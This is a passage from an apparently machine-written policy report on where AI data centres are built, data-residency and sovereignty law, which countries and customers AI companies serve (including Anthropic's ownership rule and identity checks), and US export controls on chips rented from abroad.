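The water figures are less certain. The study gives a range of 1.8 to 3.0 litres of water for evaporative cooling for each kilowatt-hour the computers use. The UAE estimate uses the top of that range because the climate is dry, while Kenya's works out at 1.2 litres, below the range. At 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, Kenya would need 20.6 million litres, nearly as much as India.

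The UAE's 34.3 million litres a year is about 94,000 litres a day. People there use more than 500 litres each a day, so the chips use as much water as fewer than 190 residents. But 1.31 megawatts is very small for an AI data centre. At the same rate, 100 megawatts of computers would use as much water as about 14,000 people, and the planned Stargate UAE campus would be up to fifty times larger than that, at up to 5 gigawatts.

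The effect also depends on how scarce water is. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, scores the UAE 4.82 out of 5 for water stress and India 3.05. The UAE gets 42% of its drinking water by removing salt from seawater, which takes energy and causes more emissions. The owner could cut the UAE cluster's water use by 98%, to 0.57 million litres a year, by submerging the chips in a cooling liquid instead.

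Syed and colleagues describe their results as order-of-magnitude estimates for comparing countries, and didn't measure any data centres. The estimates support the large gap in emissions between India and Kenya much better than the smaller gap in water use.

### What governments can do about a site

The United Kingdom has announced AI Growth Zones, where data centres will get quicker planning decisions, grid connections up to five years sooner, and discounted electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say it's too early to know whether the zones will deliver these benefits.

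There is better evidence on changing how power stations join the grid. Many grid operators make a new station wait until they have upgraded the lines to handle the busiest hours. Texas connects it first and tells it to produce less when the lines are full. Projects there connect in two to three years, compared with five to seven in much of the United States. Britain cut average waits by five years with a similar reform in 2010, but unlike Texas, it compensates stations that have to switch off, which costs customers at least £1 billion a year.

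Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend that governments offer a fast lane to data centres that meet public goals. A project might qualify if it uses clean power, pays for grid upgrades, or agrees to use less electricity when the grid is under strain. They also recommend charging developers as their applications advance, to discourage speculative requests, and supporting on-site solar power and batteries as a cleaner alternative to gas turbines. They advise against subsidising electricity or adding tax breaks, because data centres that can get connected are already profitable.

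Brazil's REDATA scheme, which became law in September 2026, suspends import duty and several other federal taxes on data-centre equipment for five years. The government estimates that it will lose 5.2 billion reais in revenue in 2026 and 1 billion in each of the next two years (Senado Federal, *Sancionada lei de incentivo para a instalação de data centers*, 2026).

Early evidence suggests that REDATA has drawn interest without speeding up construction. In a GRI survey reported by da Costa (2026) in *Redata atrai investidores, mas não acelera obras de data centers*, only 4% of respondents said the scheme's main effect was to bring projects forward. The survey came out about six weeks after the law, so it measures expectations more than results.

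Brazil's tax break for data centres requires them to use renewable or low-emission electricity. This condition has already delayed the scheme. In late November, Jornal de Brasília's *Discussão sobre gás natural atrasa benefícios fiscais para data centers* (2026) reported that ministries were still arguing over energy sources, including natural gas, and hadn't published the detailed rules. Companies feared that the scheme would lose its value. Such conditions can delay builders if the government hasn't settled which energy sources qualify.

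Kazakhstan is short of power and wants data centres to help pay for more. Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan’s Power Deficit Complicates Its AI Ambitions* describes a proposal under which an investor who builds or expands a power station could send up to 70% of the new power to large users, with the rest going to the national grid. Investors would also have to contribute to power lines and backup capacity, so that households don't pay for them. The energy ministry says an investor is interested in building a station at Ekibastuz.

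Singapore, Malaysia and South Korea require developers to assess their data centres' effect on the grid and to plan for battery storage and reductions in power use. According to Fortune (2026), these requirements may slow building in Asia and send some investment elsewhere.

A moratorium stops new data centres for a fixed time or until the government lifts it. By June 2026, legislators had proposed bills to block new development in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma, and two members of Congress, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, had proposed a national moratorium. Plaintiffs claim in lawsuits that data-centre moratoria are unconstitutional, according to a headline from the news site Heatmap listed in the newsletter Faster, Please!.

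There is little evidence yet on the effects of moratoria. In the Carnegie model, a one-year national pause would cost a planned American data centre about as much as any other one-year delay. Finland, Canada and India could then overtake the United States, which already ranks behind the UAE. A pause in one state might simply move the project, with its jobs, tax revenue and demand for water, to another state.

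### Does competition lower standards?

A company that can build in many places can make their governments compete for its investment. Each government may fear that a tax or a strict environmental review will send the investment to a neighbour, so each offers a little more or asks for a little less in return. If they all do this, the same data centres get built and the public gets less from them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say American builders already avoid political and bureaucratic obstacles by choosing friendly states. In Tennessee, xAI ran gas turbines at its Colossus data centre before it had formal air permits.

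Governments may be competing with the wrong offers. If speed matters most to builders, a place can keep its taxes and standards and still attract them by deciding quickly. In the Carnegie model, saving a full year is worth $543 million to an American builder, while the usual state tax incentives are worth $338 million. A place that saved the builder a year could refuse those incentives and still leave it about $205 million better off. Saving three months is worth only $178 million, which wouldn't make up for the lost incentives. A government therefore has to save builders a lot of time before it can ask for much in return.

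Some subsidies can also be worth as much to builders as opening sooner. India has announced a twenty-year tax holiday for foreign companies that run data centres there for customers worldwide. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it could save an eligible 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars, about as much as the site would gain by opening a year earlier. They left the tax holiday out of their main ranking because India hadn't yet put it into effect, but in an optimistic case it could lift India above the United States. They still oppose such schemes, mainly because they consider them poor value for taxpayers.

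Countries can also compete on how quickly they get data centres built. If every country cut a year from its timetable, projects would open sooner, but no country would gain much on the others. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who want a coalition of democracies to lead in building AI infrastructure, accept that shorter reviews might miss environmental risks and that rushed grid connections could strain old equipment. On-site gas turbines can save a year or more, but people nearby breathe the nitrogen oxides they produce.

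How a government saves time therefore matters more than how much it saves. Skipping an air-quality review lowers the standard, but doing the review at the same time as other permits doesn't necessarily. Indiana considered the construction and air-quality permits for a large Amazon data centre at the same time, and nearly 500 megawatts were running within 18 months. Finland also handles permits in parallel, and ranks near the top of the Carnegie list without the UAE's power to overrule objections.

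## What happens when data must stay in one place?

Rules that keep data in one place can limit where a company stores or processes it, or which governments can demand it. Pinning inference to a region controls only where the processing happens. If an American company runs the servers, US authorities may still be able to demand the data on them, even if the servers are in another country. Customers who need a guaranteed location usually pay more, and in many regions they can't get the newest models with that guarantee.

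### Storage, processing and legal reach

Suppose a hospital in Lyon wants a model to summarise patients' records, and its lawyers insist that the records stay in Europe. They could mean that the provider must keep any saved copies in Europe, that the chips processing the records must be there, or that no government outside Europe can order the provider to hand the records over. A provider can promise any one of these without the others.

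In Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are*, data residency means control over where prompts, outputs and conversation history are stored, and inference residency means control over where Claude processes requests. Neither definition covers which governments can demand the data.

Anthropic's own service wouldn't suit the hospital, because it can store data and pin inference only in the United States. According to Anthropic, image conversion and code execution also take place in the storage region. With global routing, a model running on chips in Japan could write a program that then runs in the United States.

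The hospital could use European routing on Amazon's Bedrock instead, but it couldn't exclude just one of the countries. AWS warns that the routing won't work properly if a customer's access rules block any region on the routing list. A hospital that had to keep processing in France would need a model that AWS runs entirely in its Paris region, and AWS doesn't offer any of the Claude 5.5 models that way.

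### What EU and Indian law require

AWS gives the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as an example of a residency rule that European routing can satisfy. But the GDPR doesn't generally require personal data to stay in the EU. It lets a company send data abroad in three main situations:

- The European Commission has decided that the other country protects personal data adequately.
- The company uses safeguards such as standard contract terms, and has checked that the other country's laws don't undermine them.
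- A narrow exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

The Commission's decision on the United States covers only companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The EU's highest court struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance. One reason to keep inference in Europe is that a company will then have less to change if the court strikes down the current framework too.

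India has a much stricter rule for payment data. In 2018 its central bank ordered payment companies to store full transaction data only in India. It later explained that they could process payments abroad if they deleted the foreign copies and brought the data back within one business day or 24 hours, whichever came first. In 2021 the bank barred Mastercard from taking new customers in India for almost a year for not complying.

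A French shop can keep its customers' records in America for years if it meets the GDPR's conditions. An Indian payment company can send a domestic payment to an American data centre for a fraud check, but it can't keep the transaction data there for two days. If the model's provider kept a copy for a week to detect abuse, the company would probably break the Indian rule, even though the fraud check was legal.

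### US orders for data in Europe

In 2013 American investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for emails stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and an appeals court sided with the company in 2016. In 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is in another country.

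The test is therefore whether the provider controls the data, wherever it is stored. Investigators still need a valid order, usually a warrant from a judge if they want the content of messages. If a European subsidiary holds the data, the court asks whether the American parent can obtain it. The provider can object that handing over the data would break foreign law, but the CLOUD Act provides a specific procedure for this objection only when the other country has an agreement with the United States.

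Under the GDPR, a foreign court order doesn't normally justify a transfer of personal data unless it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. A provider ordered by an American court to hand over such data could therefore have to choose between breaking American law and breaking European law.

Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, told a French Senate inquiry in June 2025 that he couldn't guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without French approval, but said this had never happened. The legal risk is real, but his answer suggests that US authorities rarely order Microsoft to hand over the kind of public-sector data the inquiry was discussing.

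A provider that receives an order for stored data can hand over only what it still has. If it deletes the hospital's records as soon as the model has answered, it has little to hand over. A strict deletion policy could therefore protect the hospital more than moving the records from Virginia to Frankfurt and storing them there.

### What a sovereign cloud changes

Sovereign clouds are meant to reduce foreign control as well as keep data in the region. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, in Germany, is separate from its other regions. Amazon runs it through German subsidiaries with staff in the EU, which makes it harder for an employee in Seattle to retrieve a customer's data. But Amazon still owns those subsidiaries, so an American court could decide that the parent company controls the data.

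France has tried a different arrangement, in which French companies run American cloud software. Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, runs Microsoft's, and S3NS, controlled by the defence company Thales, runs Google's. Microsoft couldn't comply with an order to hand over data it can't access. Bleu and S3NS still need updates from their American suppliers, so they are less protected against losing the service than against losing control of the data.

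Customers can also encrypt stored files with keys that the cloud company doesn't have. This is less useful for inference, because the chips normally have to decrypt a prompt before the model can process it. Some chips can keep the text inside a protected area of memory, but the customer then has to trust the chip's design.

The extra protection can limit the choice of models. AWS lists two of Amazon's own models, Nova Pro and Nova Lite, as available in its German sovereign region, but none of the Claude 5.5 models.

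### The EU's proposed act

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, would make ownership and control part of the rules for public buyers. It was still a proposal on 18 November, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). The act would start to apply a year after entering into force, and governments would have that year to assess which public activities need more protection.

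The Commission reports that three non-EU companies control over 70% of Europe's cloud market, while European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. It cites foreign demands for data and the risk that a foreign decision could interrupt services.

The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would create four "assurance levels" for cloud services sold to public bodies. The table combines the Commission's text with descriptions from Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) and Grosswald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*.

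| Level | Main requirements | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure in the EU | The provider's own assessment |
| 2 | Evidence of independence from non-EU countries | Independent audit |
| 3 | No control from outside the EU, and staff who are generally EU citizens, with exceptions for approved countries | Independent audit |
| 4 | No control from outside the EU, sensitive data only in the EU, and control over the software | Independent audit |

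Public bodies would need at least level 1 for ordinary work. For activities that help preserve public order, such as policing and defence, governments would choose level 2, 3 or 4. If an assessment showed that a public body needed a different service, the body would have at most 12 months to move.

The law firm William Fry argues in *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans* that the level a provider can reach depends less on its engineering than on its corporate structure and home country. An American company could build the most secure data centre in Germany and still fail level 3 because of its ownership.

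The Commission could make an exception at level 3 for companies from an approved country. That country would need an adequate data protection regime, an open market for European cloud services, and no power to make a provider disrupt its service. Its laws also couldn't let it control the provider in ways that conflict with EU rules on data access. The United States would probably struggle to qualify because of the CLOUD Act and its sanctions laws.

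*The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion, 2026), written with Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future, argues that the act would probably preserve the status quo. About 70% of public activities would fall under level 1, and American companies could still sell sovereign clouds at level 2. At the other end, Grosswald cites a Financial Times figure that the most critical tier makes up about 1% of the public procurement market.

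Grosswald expects the top tier to require European-made hardware in practice, but Irion found that the sovereignty assessment explicitly excludes hardware. The Commission's text does let buyers give credit for European hardware when they compare bids for innovative services, but that credit can't decide who wins. Irion's reading is more convincing, and under it a level 4 service could run on American chips.

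Public bodies could also buy an unapproved service if no reasonable alternative existed or if following the rules would involve "disproportionate cost", for which the article on procurement sets no figure. How widely these exceptions apply to AI could depend largely on whether an authority can reject a European service because its models are weaker.

The act's procurement rules don't apply to private companies, but the Commission could later require companies in critical sectors to assess and reduce their risks. European telecoms companies support the act but don't want sovereignty requirements to become mandatory for private operators, according to Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements*.

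### Fewer models with a guaranteed location

Residency rules matter more when a provider offers few models in the required place. AWS's list, as of 1 November 2026, shows where Bedrock customers can pin Claude models. The table covers Amazon's 33 commercial regions, not those for the US government, and counts a model as pinned if requests are routed within either a single region or a wider geography.

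| Model | Regions with a pinned option | Regions with global routing only | Can customers in the EU pin it? | Can customers in India pin it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 19 | 14 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | Yes | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16 | 17 | Yes | No |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6 | 27 | No | No |

Customers in all 33 regions can use all four models with global routing, so the restriction affects only those who need a guaranteed location. An Indian insurer that had to keep processing in India could use Opus 5 but not Opus 5.5, while a competitor without that obligation could use either. European customers had the same problem with Fable 5.1, because they could guarantee where it ran only by sending requests to a US or Canadian region.

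São Paulo, Mexico, Tel Aviv, the UAE and Bahrain, like Cape Town, were limited to global routing, with no pinned option for any of the four models. This was true even of Opus 4.6, an older model, so waiting for a model to age hadn't helped.

Market size doesn't fully explain where Amazon lets customers pin a model to a single region. Customers in Melbourne could pin Opus 5.5, but customers in Mumbai couldn't, although India is a far larger country. Japan had a pinned option for Opus 4.8, lost it with Opus 5 and got it back with Opus 5.5. Amazon may be placing models where it has suitable chips or enough demand from companies that will pay for pinning. The list doesn't include reasons or release dates, so it can't show whether residency rules delayed any of these models.

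Smaller markets can also have fewer sellers. Anthropic lists regional options for Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft in the United States, but only through Amazon in Canada. A Canadian bank that needs Claude to run in Canada therefore can't get a competing offer from Google or Microsoft. Anthropic lists no regional options for Africa, Latin America or the Middle East.

### Who pays

The customer usually pays first, through a premium of about 10% for inference that must run in one place. A company may pass this cost on to its own customers, while a public hospital has to cover it from its budget. A provider may also absorb some of the cost to win business.

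A narrow rule can cost more than the premium suggests because the provider needs backup capacity in the permitted area. Suppose a service needs 100 chips at its busiest and must keep running if any one site fails. With *n* equal sites, the total is:

chips needed = 100 × n ÷ (n − 1)

Two sites need 200 chips in total, because either must be able to handle the full load alone. Eight sites need about 114 in total. A rule that limits the service to a country with two sites therefore requires 75% more chips than one that allows eight sites across Europe. The provider could recover some of the extra cost by selling the spare capacity to customers with global routing, if it could interrupt their work in an emergency.

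Under the EU's proposed act, providers would also pay for their own audits at levels 2 to 4, with a review every year. Because these costs are fixed, they would take a larger share of a small provider's revenue. Small and medium-sized companies would get a simpler process at level 1, but they would still need the audit to compete for more sensitive contracts.

The Commission plans to offer joint procurement, in which public bodies buy cloud and AI services together. It expects to charge them an average of about 2% of what they spend, and hopes they will get lower prices in return. This figure is a projected administrative cost and doesn't include the cost of switching from an American provider to a European one.

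### Are residency rules worth the cost?

Legal protection is a good reason to control where data goes, but only if the rule addresses the actual threat. Local storage makes it easier for a country's regulators to inspect a company's records and for its courts to seize them. It does much less to stop a foreign government from ordering the company to hand them over, because that depends more on who owns the company and who can access the records than on where they are stored.

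Location also adds little protection against most hackers, who attack over the internet and can reach a badly secured server in Paris as easily as one in Virginia. The proposed act may also let providers train AI on all the data their customers enter, even if that data stays in the EU. Irion found no explicit ban on this in the act, so a public body would have to prohibit it in its contract.

Whether keeping data in one place helps a service stay running depends on what goes wrong. A European-owned service with its own software could keep running if the United States cut off access to American models. But a strict rule that data must stay in the country could make a physical disaster worse. When Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE, a customer bound by such a rule would have had fewer places to move its work. Governments could reduce this risk by allowing backups in several trusted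 countries.

Support for local industry is harder to judge, because the groups making predictions have money at stake. Connect Europe (2026), which represents European telecoms companies, wants public contracts to create opportunities for European providers. Peters (2026), writing for CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, argues the opposite in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*. Public demand could give European companies the steady income they need to build more data centres. But if most contracts need only level 1, American companies could keep much of that business, and the audits for the rest would burden small European providers most.

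## How do AI companies decide where and to whom they offer a model?

AI companies publish lists of the countries they serve, and some also check their customers' identity and ownership. Companies may offer a powerful new model only to organisations they have chosen. These limits are weaker when another company resells the model, because the developer then often knows less about the customer. They are weakest for open-weight models, which anyone with suitable chips can run.

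### Lists of supported countries

Customers can choose where a model runs only if the seller serves their country. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a list of the places they serve and treat everywhere else as unsupported. The table compares entries from Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* (as of April 2026), OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* (May) and Google's list for developers who use its Gemini models (June).

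| Country | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ethiopia | No | Yes | Yes |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | No | Yes | Yes |
| Afghanistan | No | Yes | No |
| Myanmar | No | Yes | No |
| Venezuela | No | No | Yes |
| China | No | No | No |
| Russia | No | No | No |

All three companies are American and have to follow the same US sanctions, so the law alone can't explain why they disagree about Ethiopia or Venezuela. OpenAI listed thirteen countries that Anthropic didn't, most of them with recent armed conflicts. The lists don't include reasons.

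Companies sometimes add countries they first left out. When Anthropic opened its chatbot to 95 countries in 2023, it left out Canada, where ChatGPT was already available, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic brings Claude AI to more countries but still no Canada*. Anthropic gave no reason and later added Canada. A list of supported countries may also cover only one way of buying a model. Google tells developers in unlisted countries to try Gemini through its cloud service instead.

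Companies can enforce these lists by looking up the network address that a request comes from. The address shows the rough location of the last machine to send the request, which may not be where the person is. In a forum post, *Cannot access Google's Gemini API from a Cloudflare Worker*, a developer in Melbourne reported an unsupported-location error, although Australia is on Google's list. Requests from the developer's own computer worked, but requests sent through the servers of Cloudflare, an internet company, didn't. People in unsupported countries can also get access by sending their traffic through a supported one.

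OpenAI also warns in *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* that it will block customers who use a payment method from an unlisted country. A payment method, like a network address, suggests where a customer is based but doesn't show who owns the customer. For example, a Chinese company's office in Singapore can have a Singaporean network address and bank account without hiding anything.

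### Anthropic's ownership rule

In September 2025, Anthropic extended its regional restrictions to bar organisations whose owners control them from a country where Claude isn't available, wherever the organisations operate. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) includes in this group any organisation "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions".

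If the Japanese group in the earlier example sold its Kenyan subsidiary to a company in Shenzhen, the accountant in Nairobi would lose Claude.

The 50% test can be hard to apply to a chain of owners. Suppose a Shenzhen company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a firm in Nairobi. Multiplying the shares gives the Shenzhen company 36% of the Nairobi firm, which is under the limit, but the Shenzhen company can outvote the other owners at both steps. Anthropic's rule covers control as well as majority ownership, so it would probably exclude the Nairobi firm. A company in which a Chinese investor owns 45% and there is no other large shareholder would be a harder case.

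Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rule:

- **Legal pressure:** China and similar governments can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even when the companies operate abroad.
- **Military use:** subsidiaries could use Claude to build products that end up serving hostile armed forces.
- **Copying:** they could use Claude's answers to improve their own models.

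Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described the ban as the first time a US AI company had limited sales in this way. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, Anthropic was expected to lose revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, with some of the business going to rivals. Anthropic was worth $183 billion at the time, so it could afford the loss.

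The rule didn't end the practice it targeted. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) describes reports from the following summer that Chinese companies, including Ant Group and ByteDance, had used overseas entities and cloud services to reach Claude. Anthropic responded by expanding its detection systems and closing accounts, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*.

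Some customers didn't know about the rule until much later. In November 2026, Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) reported that Anthropic would block organisations under Russian control from 12 November, including those that used Claude through cloud platforms. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) pointed out that the rule dated from 2025. An updated policy took effect on 12 November, but Anthropic had already excluded majority Russian-owned companies outside Russia.

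TMTPost's *Claude封号简史*, a Chinese history of Claude account closures, reports, citing Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing, that about 5% to 7% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later decided had broken its policies or terms. That is $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion of about $33 billion in revenue. TMTPost attributes much of this to users in China, but the figure covers every kind of violation, so it can't be used to measure how well the ownership rule works.

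### Identity and business checks

To apply an ownership rule, a company has to know who its customers are. Anthropic's commercial terms require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and how they use Claude. Anthropic began checking some users' identities in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*. It may run a check after a connection from an unsupported area or signs that someone is reselling access without permission. The user may have to provide a government identity document and a selfie.

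In June, an Anthropic spokesperson said that a new policy on identity documents applied only to a small group of users. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that these were people whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and that the documents would let them appeal.

An appeal matters because even an accurate detection system can flag many innocent people. Suppose that 2% of a million accounts break the rules, and that the system catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

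- Correctly flagged: 20,000 × 90% = 18,000
- Wrongly flagged: 980,000 × 1% = 9,800

More than a third of the flagged accounts would belong to people who had done nothing wrong. Identity documents could clear some of them, but only if the documents contain the relevant information. Anthropic's rules depend on where a customer is and who owns the customer's company, whereas a passport shows citizenship.

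In October, users complained that Anthropic had closed their accounts after they verified their identities with Russian documents, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026). One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, a supported country. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) notes that Anthropic hadn't confirmed that nationality was the cause.

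Some users with Chinese passports said they lost access after a check, while others said they kept it, which is evidence against a simple ban by passport. Anthropic can also close accounts for unrelated reasons. TMTPost describes a user who expected to be banned for being in China, but whom Anthropic removed because its system judged the user to be under 18. Anthropic had published no totals for checks or closures by 12 November, so outsiders can't tell how often it makes mistakes.

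OpenAI mainly checks organisations that want particular models or features. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a business may have to provide its legal name, address, registration number and official documents. OpenAI may compare these with government records and screen the business for risk. For identity checks, OpenAI requires a document from a supported country and accepts residence permits as well as passports. A Russian engineer living in Berlin might therefore be able to use a German residence permit, which is better evidence of where the engineer lives than a Russian passport.

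OpenAI also limits how often people can verify. When it introduced the system in April 2025, one document could verify one organisation every 90 days, as Singh reported in Business Standard. By November 2026, a person could verify only one account or organisation in total, which makes it harder for one person to open many accounts. A customer that fails the check keeps the access it already had, so verification protects OpenAI's most sensitive products more than its ordinary service.

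### Mythos and its selected users

Anthropic tightly limited who could use Mythos, its most advanced line of models in mid-2026, because of fears about cybersecurity, according to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*. Anthropic offered the general public Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5, until a US government order in June led it to take both models offline.

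Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations access to Mythos, later expanded to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. A selected company outside the United States could therefore use Mythos while most companies in San Francisco couldn't. Anthropic's rules on supported countries and ownership still applied.

Choosing users individually suits a model whose main danger is misuse by a few people. A model that is good at finding security flaws helps both a software company repair its products and a criminal break into them. Anthropic can examine 150 organisations far more thoroughly than it can examine millions of subscribers.

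This approach also gives Anthropic the power to decide who gets protection first. A bank with access can fix flaws before models of similar strength reach attackers, while a hospital in a country with no participant may have to wait. The approach works only while few people have access, because each new organisation adds employees and contractors who could misuse the model, and computers that attackers could break into.

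### Access through cloud companies

Developers try to apply their own limits when cloud companies sell their models. Anthropic (2024) included country limits in its terms for customers who used Claude on Google's cloud. Amazon Bedrock customers can use Claude only if their account and billing address are in a country that Anthropic supports, according to AWS's *How do I enable access to Anthropic Claude models on Amazon Bedrock?*.

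New Claude customers on Bedrock usually also have to complete a form with their company's name, website and industry, what they will use Claude for, and whether the users will be inside or outside the company. As of July 2026, AWS's *Request access to models* doesn't list a question about the company's owners. Amazon grants access as soon as the customer submits the form, and doesn't require the form for one of Bedrock's newer addresses.

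These steps wouldn't identify a Kenyan firm with a Chinese parent unless the firm volunteered the information. Amazon may know more from its other checks on customers, but it would have to compare that information with Anthropic's rule. The reports about Ant Group and ByteDance suggest this weakness is real, since they described cloud services as one of the routes.

A customer can also resell access. Anthropic prohibits this without its approval, because one account may then serve hundreds of people Anthropic has never checked. An approved reseller can check its own customers, but Anthropic then depends on how carefully the reseller does so.

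Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, has given up much of this control. It can turn customers away from its own service, but other companies, including Amazon, also host the model. Amazon requires its use-case form only for Anthropic's models. A company that Anthropic turns away could therefore buy access to Kimi K3 from any host that accepts it, or run the model on its own chips.

This lets Moonshot's model reach customers Moonshot has never dealt with, though other hosts collect much of the revenue. It also makes Anthropic's limits less effective. If Kimi K3 does a task as well as Claude, a customer who loses access to Claude has to do little more than switch models. The limits matter mainly for tasks on which Claude is clearly better.

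### Reasons companies give, and some they may not

AI companies limit access to their models partly to prevent copying, which restricting the data centre's location can't do. In distillation, a company sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Suppose it collects a million answers of 1,000 tokens each from Claude Fable 5.2. Those billion output tokens would cost $40,000 at list prices, or $44,000 if the company required them to be processed in the United States. The answers would be equally useful for training wherever they were generated, and the price wouldn't deter a serious competitor, so Anthropic has to find out who is asking and why.

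Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit all customers, including American ones, from using Claude to train a competing model. But Anthropic may struggle to enforce this ban against a company in China, and may not notice the copying if the questions come from many accounts. The separate rule about ownership avoids both problems by excluding the company in advance. It also excludes many businesses that have no interest in training models, such as a Chinese-owned accounting firm.

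Companies also have to obey US law. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to provide access to people or countries under US sanctions, or to provide it without a required export licence. Local law can affect the terms of an offer without stopping it. For example, Google requires developers to use its paid service for apps they offer in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, according to a term quoted in rayan's *Gemini API Paid Services Usage*. European data protection rules are a plausible reason, because a provider may handle data differently on a free service.

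Limited capacity explains why a company releases a model in stages better than it explains why the company leaves out a particular country. Anthropic can serve Ethiopia with chips in Europe, so adding the country wouldn't require a new data centre. Ethiopian customers would add to demand, but so would new customers anywhere else.

Commercial motives may also matter, though companies have less reason to publish them. A small market may not bring in enough revenue to cover legal advice, customer support and fraud losses. A company that charges less for subscriptions in some countries, as OpenAI does in India, needs to know where its customers live. Strict limits on where a model is offered and to whom may also improve a developer's standing with the US government, which is a regulator and a possible customer.

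Anthropic's ownership rule makes it harder for Chinese competitors to learn from Claude, so it serves the company's interests as well as its stated security aims. In the same announcement, Anthropic called for strong export controls, which would also hold those competitors back. The revenue it gave up is some evidence that security mattered to the decision. But a company might also give up that revenue to stop competitors from copying a much larger business.

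### Are companies making foreign policy?

When Anthropic excludes companies because of the country that controls them, its decision is much like a trade restriction, which governments usually impose. But voters can't remove Anthropic's executives, and a customer has few ways to challenge the decision.

A Kenyan company that lost access would normally have to take its dispute to a private arbitrator in San Francisco, under Californian law. Anthropic can suspend a customer that it reasonably believes is breaking its rules. It promises to make reasonable efforts to give written notice, but accepts no liability for losses the suspension causes. OpenAI doesn't explain individual verification decisions, and its staff can't override them.

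Anthropic replies that responsible companies "can and should take decisive action" to keep their technology from hostile governments. A developer can learn what a new model can do months before any legislature could pass a law about it. Anthropic adopted its ownership rule more than a year before the American rule on remote access to chips took effect, and the American rule still deals more with hardware than with sales of tokens. If companies had waited for a law, anyone who could pay might have had access in the meantime.

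This reply is convincing for Mythos, because a mistaken release would be hard to undo and a delay can be temporary. It is much less convincing for a country list that stays in place for years without explanation. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June, the company argued that such decisions should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic's own country list leaves out Ethiopia without a stated reason, so it doesn't meet that standard.

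A company acting alone also can't stop its rivals from serving the customers it refuses. Anthropic expected to lose some business to rivals when it adopted the ownership rule. A law could bind all American sellers, but it couldn't withdraw the copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded.

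## How do governments control computing power rented from abroad?

The United States controls rented computing power by controlling exports of the chips that provide it. Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is the computing power of about 760 H100 chips, a small part of a modern AI data centre. The rule covers renting chips, but it's unclear whether it covers buying tokens. It also doesn't stop Chinese companies from renting chips inside the United States.

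### How Chinese companies could rent chips they couldn't buy

In October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China. These controls applied to deliveries of chips, so a company in Shenzhen that couldn't import a chip could still rent one in Malaysia and send its work there over the internet.

The gap predates the chip controls. In 2009, BIS concluded that its export rules didn't cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A cloud customer receives the results of a computation but not the machine, so BIS didn't consider the service an export.

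An early example was iFlytek, a Chinese voice-technology company on a US blacklist. It couldn't buy NVIDIA's A100 chips but could rent them through third parties, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls* by the American think tank CSIS. CSIS pointed out that a long rental lets a company train its own models, much as if it owned the chips.

BIS closed a related gap in November 2023, when it began requiring a licence to export advanced chips to companies with a headquarters or parent company in China, wherever they operated. A Shenzhen company's subsidiary in Singapore could no longer buy the chips freely, but it could still rent them from a Singaporean owner.

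Exporters can also apply for a licence to sell certain chips to China, under conditions published in the Federal Register (2026) in January. Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what American customers get, and the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

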